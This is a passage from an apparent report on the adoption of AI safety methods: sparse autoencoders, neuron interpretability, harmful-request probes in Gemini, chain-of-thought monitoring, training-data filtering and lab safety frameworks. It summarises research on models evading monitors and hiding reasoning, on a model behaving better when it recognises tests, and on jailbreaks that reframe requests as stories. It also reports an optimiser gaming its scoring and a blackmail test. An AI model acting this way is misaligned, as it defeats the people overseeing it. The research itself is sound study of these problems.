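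The second term also makes the SAE underestimate how strongly a feature is present. If a single feature of true strength a is present, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = a − λ/2. With a = 2 and λ = 0.4, the SAE's estimate is 1.8. Researchers have published many refinements to SAEs. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, proposes one that reduces such biases.

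### SAEs on a production model

Researchers turned to SAEs because individual neurons seemed uninterpretable. For example, a well-known neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding, and used an SAE to split the activations of a very small language model into parts that were easier to interpret.

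In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic did the same with Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that customers were using. Their largest SAE had 34 million features. One became active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. When the researchers fixed its strength at ten times its normal maximum, Claude claimed to be the bridge. Strengthening a feature for scam emails made Claude write a scam email, which it would normally refuse to do. These results are good evidence that some features affect the model's behaviour and don't merely accompany certain words.

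But about two-thirds of the features in the largest SAE never became active, and the striking examples didn't show that an SAE could do a practical job better than a simpler tool. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later described a broader hope, the "tantalizing possibility" that researchers could understand AI systems before those systems became overwhelmingly powerful.

### Google DeepMind's practical test

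Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the missing comparison in 2025. They reasoned that SAEs should already make something new possible if they would one day help with ambitious tasks. They chose to test the detection of harmful requests, including those that users had disguised with jailbreaks. To make the test realistic, they trained the detectors with some jailbreaks and tested them on others. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

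An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, scoring 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. No single SAE feature could separate even the training examples properly. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. The researchers had expected SAEs to do well on unfamiliar prompts, because a detector that used only a few meaningful features would have less chance to learn accidental patterns.

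Part of the problem was lost information. Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the SAE's approximate copy of the activations, and these also did worse on unfamiliar prompts, by 0.04 to 0.05. "Harmful intent" also may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would struggle with this task.

SAEs did help expose one flaw in the data. In an early version, only the harmless examples included questions, and an SAE feature for question marks revealed this. Correcting the data helped the linear probe too, so the comparison slightly understates what SAEs contributed. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that simple methods without SAEs could spot flaws in data about as well.

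Smith and colleagues made fundamental SAE research a lower priority, citing their own negative results and several others. They speculated that the field had over-invested in SAEs but kept them as a tool, especially for exploring unexplained behaviour. Later evidence supports their caution. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features in an artificial test where those features were known.

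On 1 December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that the wider team had also moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring the results. Less than three weeks later, Google DeepMind released its largest set of SAEs, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. Producing it required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters in total. The release was meant to help outside researchers study problems such as jailbreaks and false statements. It shows that SAEs still had users in research, but it doesn't show that anyone needed them to build Gemma.

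### The return to neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) shows that neurons can describe a model's calculations with as few active parts as SAE features can. If neurons are readable after all, researchers may not need SAEs to decompose a model.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, made the broader case in October. Cammarata had helped find the original example that convinced many researchers that networks pack unrelated concepts together, and now thinks they misread it. The paper treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "neuron poles". It estimates that about 90% of these poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and another 7% or so have two related jobs. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about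 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but that figure isn't comparable with the 90% because the models, tools and criteria differ. Cammarata also warns that the 90% depends on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron that Cammarata describes first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself".

In Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran more precise tests. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the part of a Qwen model they studied, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using these descriptions, a judge model could tell text that activates a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, so this accuracy doesn't mean the descriptions are 95% complete.

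Shone and Dunlap (2026), at Anthropic, separately reached a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron activates for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel author John, and in both cases it contributes the word "John". A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

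Even if neurons are readable, there may be too many to follow. The blog post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied Goodfire's 2.9% limit to 23 open models. The share of neurons a model had to keep fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold.

Neurons also have a similar practical record to SAEs. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) used an AI agent or a simple similarity search to select neurons for detecting harmful text. These neurons generally did better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons did help an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models. Both neurons and SAEs seem most useful for exploration, since a trained classifier can't find a problem that nobody thought to label.

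### Probes in Gemini

Smith and colleagues said in 2025 that linear probes could already provide cheap monitoring. Several of them then worked on *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Checking every request with a second language model can double the cost of running a chatbot if the second model is as capable as the first. A probe adds very little to the cost because it uses activations that the chatbot has to compute anyway.

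Cybersecurity is difficult for such a detector because a student who asks how the 2017 Equifax breach worked uses much the same words as an attacker. When attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than caught attacks. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests and missed 8.6% of short attacks. If a million requests included 100 attacks, it would catch about 91 of them and flag about 7,000 harmless requests. Kramár and colleagues therefore weighted a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack when they calculated each detector's overall error.

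#### Long inputs

The simplest probe scores every token and takes the average. This works on short prompts but fails on long ones, such as a harmful request attached to a large collection of code. The probe missed 99% of attacks in the long tests, where prompts averaged about 900,000 tokens. Suppose each token of a 50-token harmful request scores 4 and every harmless token scores −1. The request averages 4 on its own, but the average falls to almost exactly −1 when the request is inside a 900,000-token prompt.

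An attention probe averages over tokens using learned weights, but it still missed 88%. Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax design uses the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average, so harmless text can't dilute the signal. However, a long prompt creates many chances for a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scored too high, a 900,000-token prompt would set off the probe 59% of the time.

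The selected probe takes a weighted average over each ten-token window and uses the highest score. This makes a stray token less likely to cause an alarm, while a short harmful passage still produces a high score.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe with a simple average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
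| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Selected probe with ten-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Probe from an automated search | 4.8% | 1.7% | 2.53% |
| Attention probe with long prompts in its training | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much. The automated search used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions. It tested about 2,500 probe designs and independently produced one similar to MultiMax. The researchers had to monitor it closely. When they used AlphaEvolve to improve jailbreaks, some prompts scored well because they were so long that they crashed the server, and the scoring counted a missing response as a success.

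In Kramár and colleagues' detailed results, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro both had lower overall error than any probe. The results therefore don't support their statement at one point that probes outperform language models, which they say probes do at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Elsewhere they more fairly call the performance "comparable", which is still impressive for a detector that costs almost nothing to run.

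#### The cost of two stages

Kramár and colleagues got the best results by combining the two. The probe handles the cases it scores as clearly harmless or clearly harmful, and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. If the probe costs P per request, the language model costs L, and the probe passes on a share q, the average cost is

P + qL

Suppose the language model costs $1,000 for a million requests and the probe costs a ten-thousandth of that, or 10 cents. If the probe sends only the uncertain 8% of requests to the language model, the language model costs $80 and the total is $80.10. Almost all of that is spent on the uncertain cases, so a better probe saves money mainly by sending fewer requests to the language model.

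In the experiments, passing on 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. Kramár and colleagues estimate that this combination costs about a fiftieth as much as using Flash for everything. That would be $20 in the example, not the $80 implied by 8% of requests. Prompt length could explain the difference, since a language model costs more to run on longer text. If the uncertain prompts were on average a quarter as long as the rest, checking them would cost about $20. The margins of error are wide and mostly overlap, so the savings are much better established than the improvement in accuracy.

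#### Deployment and adaptive attacks

Google DeepMind has added probes against cyberattack misuse to the public versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues say that their findings informed this work. As with RLHF, the researchers worked inside the company that adopted their method, and they collaborated with the team that added the probes. The evidence of deployment comes from Google. The experiments used test prompts, so they don't measure how many real attackers the probes stop.

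Attackers can still get harmful requests past both the probe and Flash. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each harmful request as part of a story, and a second check confirmed that the answer would still be harmful. The selected probe missed 42% of these requests and Flash missed 21%. Another probe missed only 4%, but it also flagged 44% of long harmless prompts, which would make it useless in practice. The attack didn't require much skill, because a more elaborate method that learned from its failures did not do significantly better than a single rewrite.

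Kramár and colleagues admit that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and cite research suggesting that doing so may be impossible. Probes are therefore best used as one layer of defense among several, one that takes little compute, as in Anthropic's newest classifiers.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and developers can read it, usually by having a second model do so. This is easier to set up than interpretability because it needs neither activations nor a specially trained detector. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, describes using one AI agent to review another's actions and written reasoning as typical practice. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues,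 2025) recommends investing in monitoring written reasoning but warns that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which AISI published in December, found that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. One reason is that models need to write down less. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without any written working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving things out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. In simulated escapes from restricted environments, they more often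 got past monitors that saw only their actions.

AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that requires long reasoning. But OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that monitorability will keep declining as models become more intelligent. OpenAI calls monitorability a "core pillar" of its safety cases and has so far relied on written reasoning for it, so a safety case that was sound for one model may not hold for the next.

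The decline gives laboratories a stronger reason to look at activations. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) cites the decline as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team changed direction. The team used to focus on fully understanding how models work. It now favours research that could help safety work immediately or within about 18 months, such as detecting bad intentions that a model doesn't write down. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier.

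### Interpretability and release decisions

Anthropic first tested interpretability as a way to audit models by training a model with a hidden flaw and asking four teams, who weren't told what the flaw was, to find it. Three succeeded, using SAEs and other methods such as searching the training data. The exercise therefore shows that SAEs can contribute to an audit, but not that the teams needed them.

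Anthropic then used interpretability in a real assessment before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. The model behaved very well in Anthropic's tests but often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. The researchers used SAEs and other tools to find activations associated with this recognition, suppressed them, and ran the tests again. Misbehaviour increased in some cases, which showed that the good results depended partly on the model recognising the tests. Ordinary tests could not have revealed this. Anthropic described the findings in its system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, and released the model.

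More recent assessments follow the same pattern. Lindsey notes that, according to the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card, the model is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This result helped change the interpretability team's priorities, but Anthropic still released the model. After Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, the team also helped investigate why.

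Interpretability is not known to have delayed, stopped or altered a release in any of these cases. It may have made Anthropic more confident in a decision to release, but there is no public evidence that Anthropic would have decided differently without it.

As of December 2026, SAEs are mostly at level 1. Laboratories use them as research tools, and Anthropic has used them in at least one pre-release assessment, but this isn't routine use by developers. Probes have reached level 4 at Google DeepMind, and arguably level 5 because they changed the design of Gemini's safeguards, though only Google has reported this.

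## Removing dangerous material from training data

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, can run it without probes and classifiers. With a little more training, they can also stop it from refusing harmful requests. Pretraining data filtering acts earlier, by removing dangerous material from the text a model first learns from, so that an attacker has less to recover.

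### Deep Ignorance

The most thorough public test of the idea came largely from outside the big laboratories. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at the non-profit research group EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford trained several language models from scratch, some on filtered text and others on unfiltered text. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune (2025) that public research of this kind is rare because it is expensive and slow.

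O'Brien and colleagues first defined the unwanted knowledge using WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. Each question has four options, but always picking the longest one gives the right answer 46% of the time. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a stricter version, in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare the options.

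The filter has two stages. First, a program searched the training text for keywords that a language model had drawn from 24,453 biology documents. More than 90% of the training documents contained fewer than two keywords and were kept without further checks. A small classifier then separated dangerous material from ordinary biology in the rest, which took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. In the text for the last part of training, the keywords flagged 9.4% of documents and the classifier cleared nearly half of those, leaving 5.0% to remove. For the main part of training, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and removed every document the keywords flagged, 8.4% of the total, because they preferred losing some harmless biology to missing something dangerous.

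The filtered models did no better than chance on the stricter test. On the multiple-choice test, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, as intended, but higher than models protected by circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful text. Filtering did not appear to lower scores on general knowledge and common sense.

Filtering had a much clearer advantage once O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models:

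| Attack | Filtering | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on 305 million tokens of the unwanted biology | Substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps | Gave way more than ten times sooner |
| Retraining on ordinary encyclopaedia text | No effect on the filtered model | Protection quickly failed |
| Putting a passage that contains the answer in the prompt | Model used the passage | Model mostly failed to use it |
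| Retraining and a passage together | Failed | Failed |

The second row also matters to honest users, because companies often retrain open-weight models on their own documents and could remove circuit breaking by accident.

Ten thousand training steps is still a modest obstacle. The attack took 17 hours on two specialised chips and used about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker who can manage 100 steps can probably manage thousands. They think collecting good training text would be harder, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. The need to collect that text would probably stop an amateur, but a group with trained biologists could gather papers itself.

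The third row shows a limit of the method. A filtered model hasn't learned the dangerous facts, but it can still read them, for example through a web search. O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone with the search tool could look the facts up without the model. That is persuasive for single facts, but less so for a capable model that can explain a difficult paper or combine several. Experiments on a 6.9-billion-parameter model without chatbot training can't show whether the reply holds for such a model. Combining filtering with circuit breaking helped when a passage in the prompt supplied the facts, though no combination withstood the last attack.

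Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. Other researchers had removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise facts found in only a few documents to help with biology, whereas it can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes from almost any text.

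Later work has mostly tried to make filtering more precise or harder to undo. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens and keeps the rest of the document, which reduces unwanted abilities as much as removing whole documents does, with less harm to wanted ones. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) adds training steps to make a model worse at predicting the unwanted text, using medical papers as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much retraining text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone.

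### Anthropic's experiment

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) came out in the same month as *Deep Ignorance* and described a similar experiment at Anthropic. The team compared six ways of finding information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons so that they could remove it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions was the best at sorting artificial test documents, but it was too expensive to run on the whole training set. A much smaller model that the team trained on labelled examples did nearly as well.

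Chen and colleagues tried the small classifier alone and with Claude as a second check. Adding Claude made the results worse, and the model trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on dangerous knowledge than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect this happened because real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents on which Claude had done so well.

Filtering with the small classifier alone cut accuracy on the dangerous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's margin over chance (2.9 of 8.7 points). Scores on tests of general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly. The result is real but small, partly because the unfiltered model scored so little above chance to begin with. Chen and colleagues did not test retraining, the attack that filtering had resisted best in *Deep Ignorance*, and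 left it to future work.

A company that keeps its weights private has less need for such resistance. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* explains that filtering yields a single model with fixed abilities, so a developer who wants a second version for vetted virologists has to train it separately. If Anthropic had filtered out the knowledge that Mythos users need, it could not have built both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from one model.

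Anthropic and the research company AE Studio have tested a way around this, called GRAM. It stores each kind of sensitive knowledge in a separate set of neurons, which the developer can delete or keep. With four kinds of knowledge, one training run gives 16 (2⁴) possible versions of the model. GRAM worked as well as filtering the training data in models of up to 5 billion parameters, but Anthropic has not used it in any Claude model and is unsure whether it will.

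### Filtering in released models

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (5 August 2025) reports that the company filtered the two open-weight models' training data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, reusing filters from its 2024 model GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's study of how attackers might retrain gpt-oss, adds that the company roughly halved the amount of text it took from several biology datasets.

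OpenAI can't have got the idea from *Deep Ignorance*, which appeared that same August. OpenAI's account of the filters refers only to its own earlier work on GPT-4o. It may have drawn on older research, since people had been filtering toxic text for years. O'Brien and colleagues list OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic among the developers that had publicly mentioned filtering for harmful content. None had given precise details of what it removed, how much, or how well the filter worked. Biderman said that laboratories keep quiet about training data because of competition and copyright. We therefore know that OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss, but not whether the filter made much difference.

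"Safety filtering" can also mean removing very different kinds of material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists "safety pretraining data filtering" among its safeguards, but the filter mainly removed personal data and sexual content. The developers plan to add detection aimed at particular harms for later models.

Makers of biological models have gone further. These models learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, so dangerous data are easier to identify. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, other animals and plants. The training data for ESM3-open exclude a large set of viral proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls filtering "the safeguard of choice" for such models.

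#### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI has published the clearest figures for a large language model. In October 2026 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model made by further training its earlier Kimi K3. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at hacking during this training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. The company traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

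Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of its choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
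| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal lowered the score by 9.5 points, about a sixth of the improvement over K3. The released model can therefore hack far better than its predecessor. One likely reason the drop was so small is that hacking overlaps heavily with ordinary programming, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Anthropic warns in its post on GRAM that some abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. The test also gave the model the source code and a hint, and filtering training data does little to stop a model from using material in the prompt.

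K3.1 Pro may not resist retraining as the *Deep Ignorance* models did. Those models never saw most of the unwanted text. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a "post-trained version" of K3, so K3.1 Pro probably retained anything K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining.

Moonshot aims not to publish weights that would make the world's most capable hacking model freely available. It justified releasing K3.1 Pro by reporting that the model was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Outsiders can't run Moonshot's internal test to check this. Moonshot may also have had a legal motive. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that China had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools a week earlier, although Moonshot must have chosen its training data before then.

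Maier's summary of the announcement mentions no published research behind the decision. Moonshot seems to have found a problem in its own measurements and removed the data it thought responsible, a step an engineer could easily think of without reading *Deep Ignorance*. The paper may still have influenced people there, but nothing public shows it.

### Adding documents instead

If filtering does little to prevent bad behaviour, developers could try adding examples of good behaviour to the training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models the same size as those in *Deep Ignorance*, whose lead author, Kyle O'Brien, also worked on the later paper. Training data contains many descriptions of AI systems that deceive or overpower people, and Tice and colleagues suspected that models trained on these descriptions learn to predict the same behaviour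 of themselves.

Researchers wrote questions that offer an AI assistant a choice between an aligned action and a tempting misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown. They then used other language models to generate millions of news stories, papers and plot summaries about AI systems in similar situations. They trained one model on text that included about 1% documents in which the AI behaves well, another on text that included 1% documents in which it behaves badly, and a third on text with most discussion of AI removed.

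| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions used to write the documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI, and doing both was no better than only adding examples. The second column of results is more convincing because no documents had been written for those questions. The advantage remained after later training on conversations and preferences. When the prompt asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on the good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

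Tice and colleagues designed the method to be easy to adopt. Developers need only extra documents, not a new training algorithm or a filter, and most of the benefit came from adding the documents during the last tenth of pretraining. Average scores on seven tests of ability fell by at most 4 percentage points, which is a low safety tax (the performance, money or effort given up to use a safety technique).

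OpenAI tried it within months. Its *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes training a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 of the documents, then giving it reasoning training like that of a commercial model. The model trained on good behaviour still did best on the original questions, but by a smaller margin. In more realistic tests, where models acted as agents, it did no better than a model trained without the documents. In several conversation tests, even the model trained on bad behaviour beat the one trained on neither, so training on text about alignment may have mattered more than whether the behaviour described was good or bad.

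OpenAI concluded that the documents "did not meaningfully improve" its model's alignment. The experiment doesn't rule the method out, because OpenAI used about 340 million tokens of documents, roughly a sixteenth of what Tice and colleagues had used, and left out its usual safety training. But it is the best available test of whether their result holds at a commercial laboratory.

Anthropic trains its production models on documents about Claude's constitution, a method similar to the one Tice and colleagues describe in *Alignment Pretraining*. But Anthropic was already training models on artificial documents in 2025 and presents the method as an extension of its own work. Kutasov and colleagues combined the constitution documents with stories of AI systems that behave admirably. In one experiment, a large set of both cut the rate of blackmail in a fictional test from 65% to 19%, and improvements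 of this kind persisted through reinforcement learning. No laboratory has publicly reported using the documents or recipe from *Alignment Pretraining* in a released model.

As of December 2026, filtering has reached level 4 among makers of biological models and probably at OpenAI, which has used the same filters for at least two releases. It reached level 5 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, because Moonshot changed the model's training data after measuring a danger. The evidence for this comes from Moonshot itself. *Deep Ignorance* remains at level 1, since no developer is known to have filtered a model because of it. *Alignment Pretraining* is also at level 1, though Anthropic's related method is at level 4 within that company.

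## Capability thresholds and safety cases at AI laboratories

Filters and classifiers cost money and block some harmless work, so a laboratory has to decide when a model is dangerous enough to need them. A laboratory that decides just before a launch has a strong motive to conclude that the model doesn't need them. Capability thresholds are meant to settle this earlier, through a published if-then commitment. If a model has a specified dangerous capability, the laboratory must have specified safeguards in place before releasing it, or sometimes before continuing to train it.

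### Testing for dangerous abilities

Laboratories run dangerous-capability evaluations to find out whether a model has reached a threshold. Some are written exams in subjects such as virology. In others, the model attempts a long task, such as one that would take an expert two to eight hours. In an uplift trial, volunteers attempt part of a dangerous project, or a harmless stand-in for it, and researchers compare the results of those who could use the model with those of volunteers who couldn't.

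A low score is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability unless the testers tried hard to get a high one. If a model completes a task in 10% of attempts, an attacker who can make ten attempts and recognise a success has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting at least one. Anthropic (2026) admits in its policy change log that some of its early evaluations left out basic techniques such as taking the best of several attempts, though it judged that this was unlikely to have hidden much capability.

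Anthropic's first policy also called for a safety margin, so that a model trained with about six times the effective computing power would still fall below the threshold. To establish that margin, the company relied on observation and rough predictions rather than one set of tests designed for the purpose, because it had no method for making confident predictions.

### Two of Anthropic's thresholds

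Anthropic's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons worked much as intended. In October 2024 the company published a plan for the safeguards it would need once a model crossed the threshold, including real-time classifiers, slower monitoring afterwards, and quick fixes for jailbreaks. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under these protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. The commitment therefore gave Anthropic a reason to build its classifiers before it had a model that required them.

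However, the protections had a large gap from May 2025 to April 2026, when the classifiers did not run on conversations with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself, but for those 11 months it had not fully kept its side of the commitment.

A threshold for AI research proved much harder to apply. A model that can do this research could help to build more dangerous successors, or sabotage them. The commitment had two parts:

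- **If** a model could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic", it had crossed the threshold, which Anthropic called AI R&D-4.
- **Then** Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most pressing risks from a model with goals of its own and explained how the company had reduced them.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. Anthropic also published a Risk Report that month. According to *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, the report's finding about the model's abilities rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees because most tests of autonomous work had become too easy for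 models.

In its summary of the review, METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 people at random and all of them had answered no, we could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 17% of their colleagues would have said yes. A survey of opinions is also an indirect way to measure what a model can do.

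Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This was a sensible response to a threshold that had become unclear. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the threshold when it rewrote the whole policy.

### From METR to twelve companies

METR helped invent these commitments. It began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano had founded after his work on RLHF. In early 2023 the team tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and found that it could not. The team then developed the idea of a "responsible scaling policy". Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023 and credited the team with inspiring it.

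OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, governments got more companies to promise to publish frameworks. Twelve had done so by the time *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared them. This was fast compared with a car standard, which takes years, though a company can publish a policy without its rivals' agreement.

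### What the laws take over

Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union then built rules on the companies' frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". A company can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice, and must then give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria for managing risk. The EU has therefore adopted the laboratories' practice of writing frameworks and set minimum requirements for their contents.

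California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. It also requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. New York's RAISE Act, as Governor Kathy Hochul announced it in December 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

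California's approach makes voluntary promises enforceable but lets companies choose what to promise, so a company can limit its obligations by promising less. Anthropic now publishes a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties, alongside its own policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a complaint from Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, that the framework contains no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the framework was necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right, the law applies to a weaker document than Anthropic's own policy, which inspired the law.

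### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, at the non-profit SaferAI, assessed what the frameworks commit companies to do, using 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on every criterion and gave quotations and reasons for all 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, with 8%.

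They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best existing framework on every criterion:

| Part of risk management | Median company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: finding the risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis: deciding how much risk is acceptable | 17% | 39% |
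| Overall | 18% | 54% |

All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Most used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them, whereas an aviation regulator can set a maximum rate of catastrophic failures. Most also scored near zero on looking for dangers outside a fixed list. Phrases such as "may consider" left companies free to decide whether to pause development. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

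The scores measure what companies wrote down, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly. The criteria for good practice came from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who also helped with the scoring, and other experts might choose different ones. These limitations are a weaker explanation for the gap between the median and the peer ceiling, because at least one competitor had already made each of the missing commitments.

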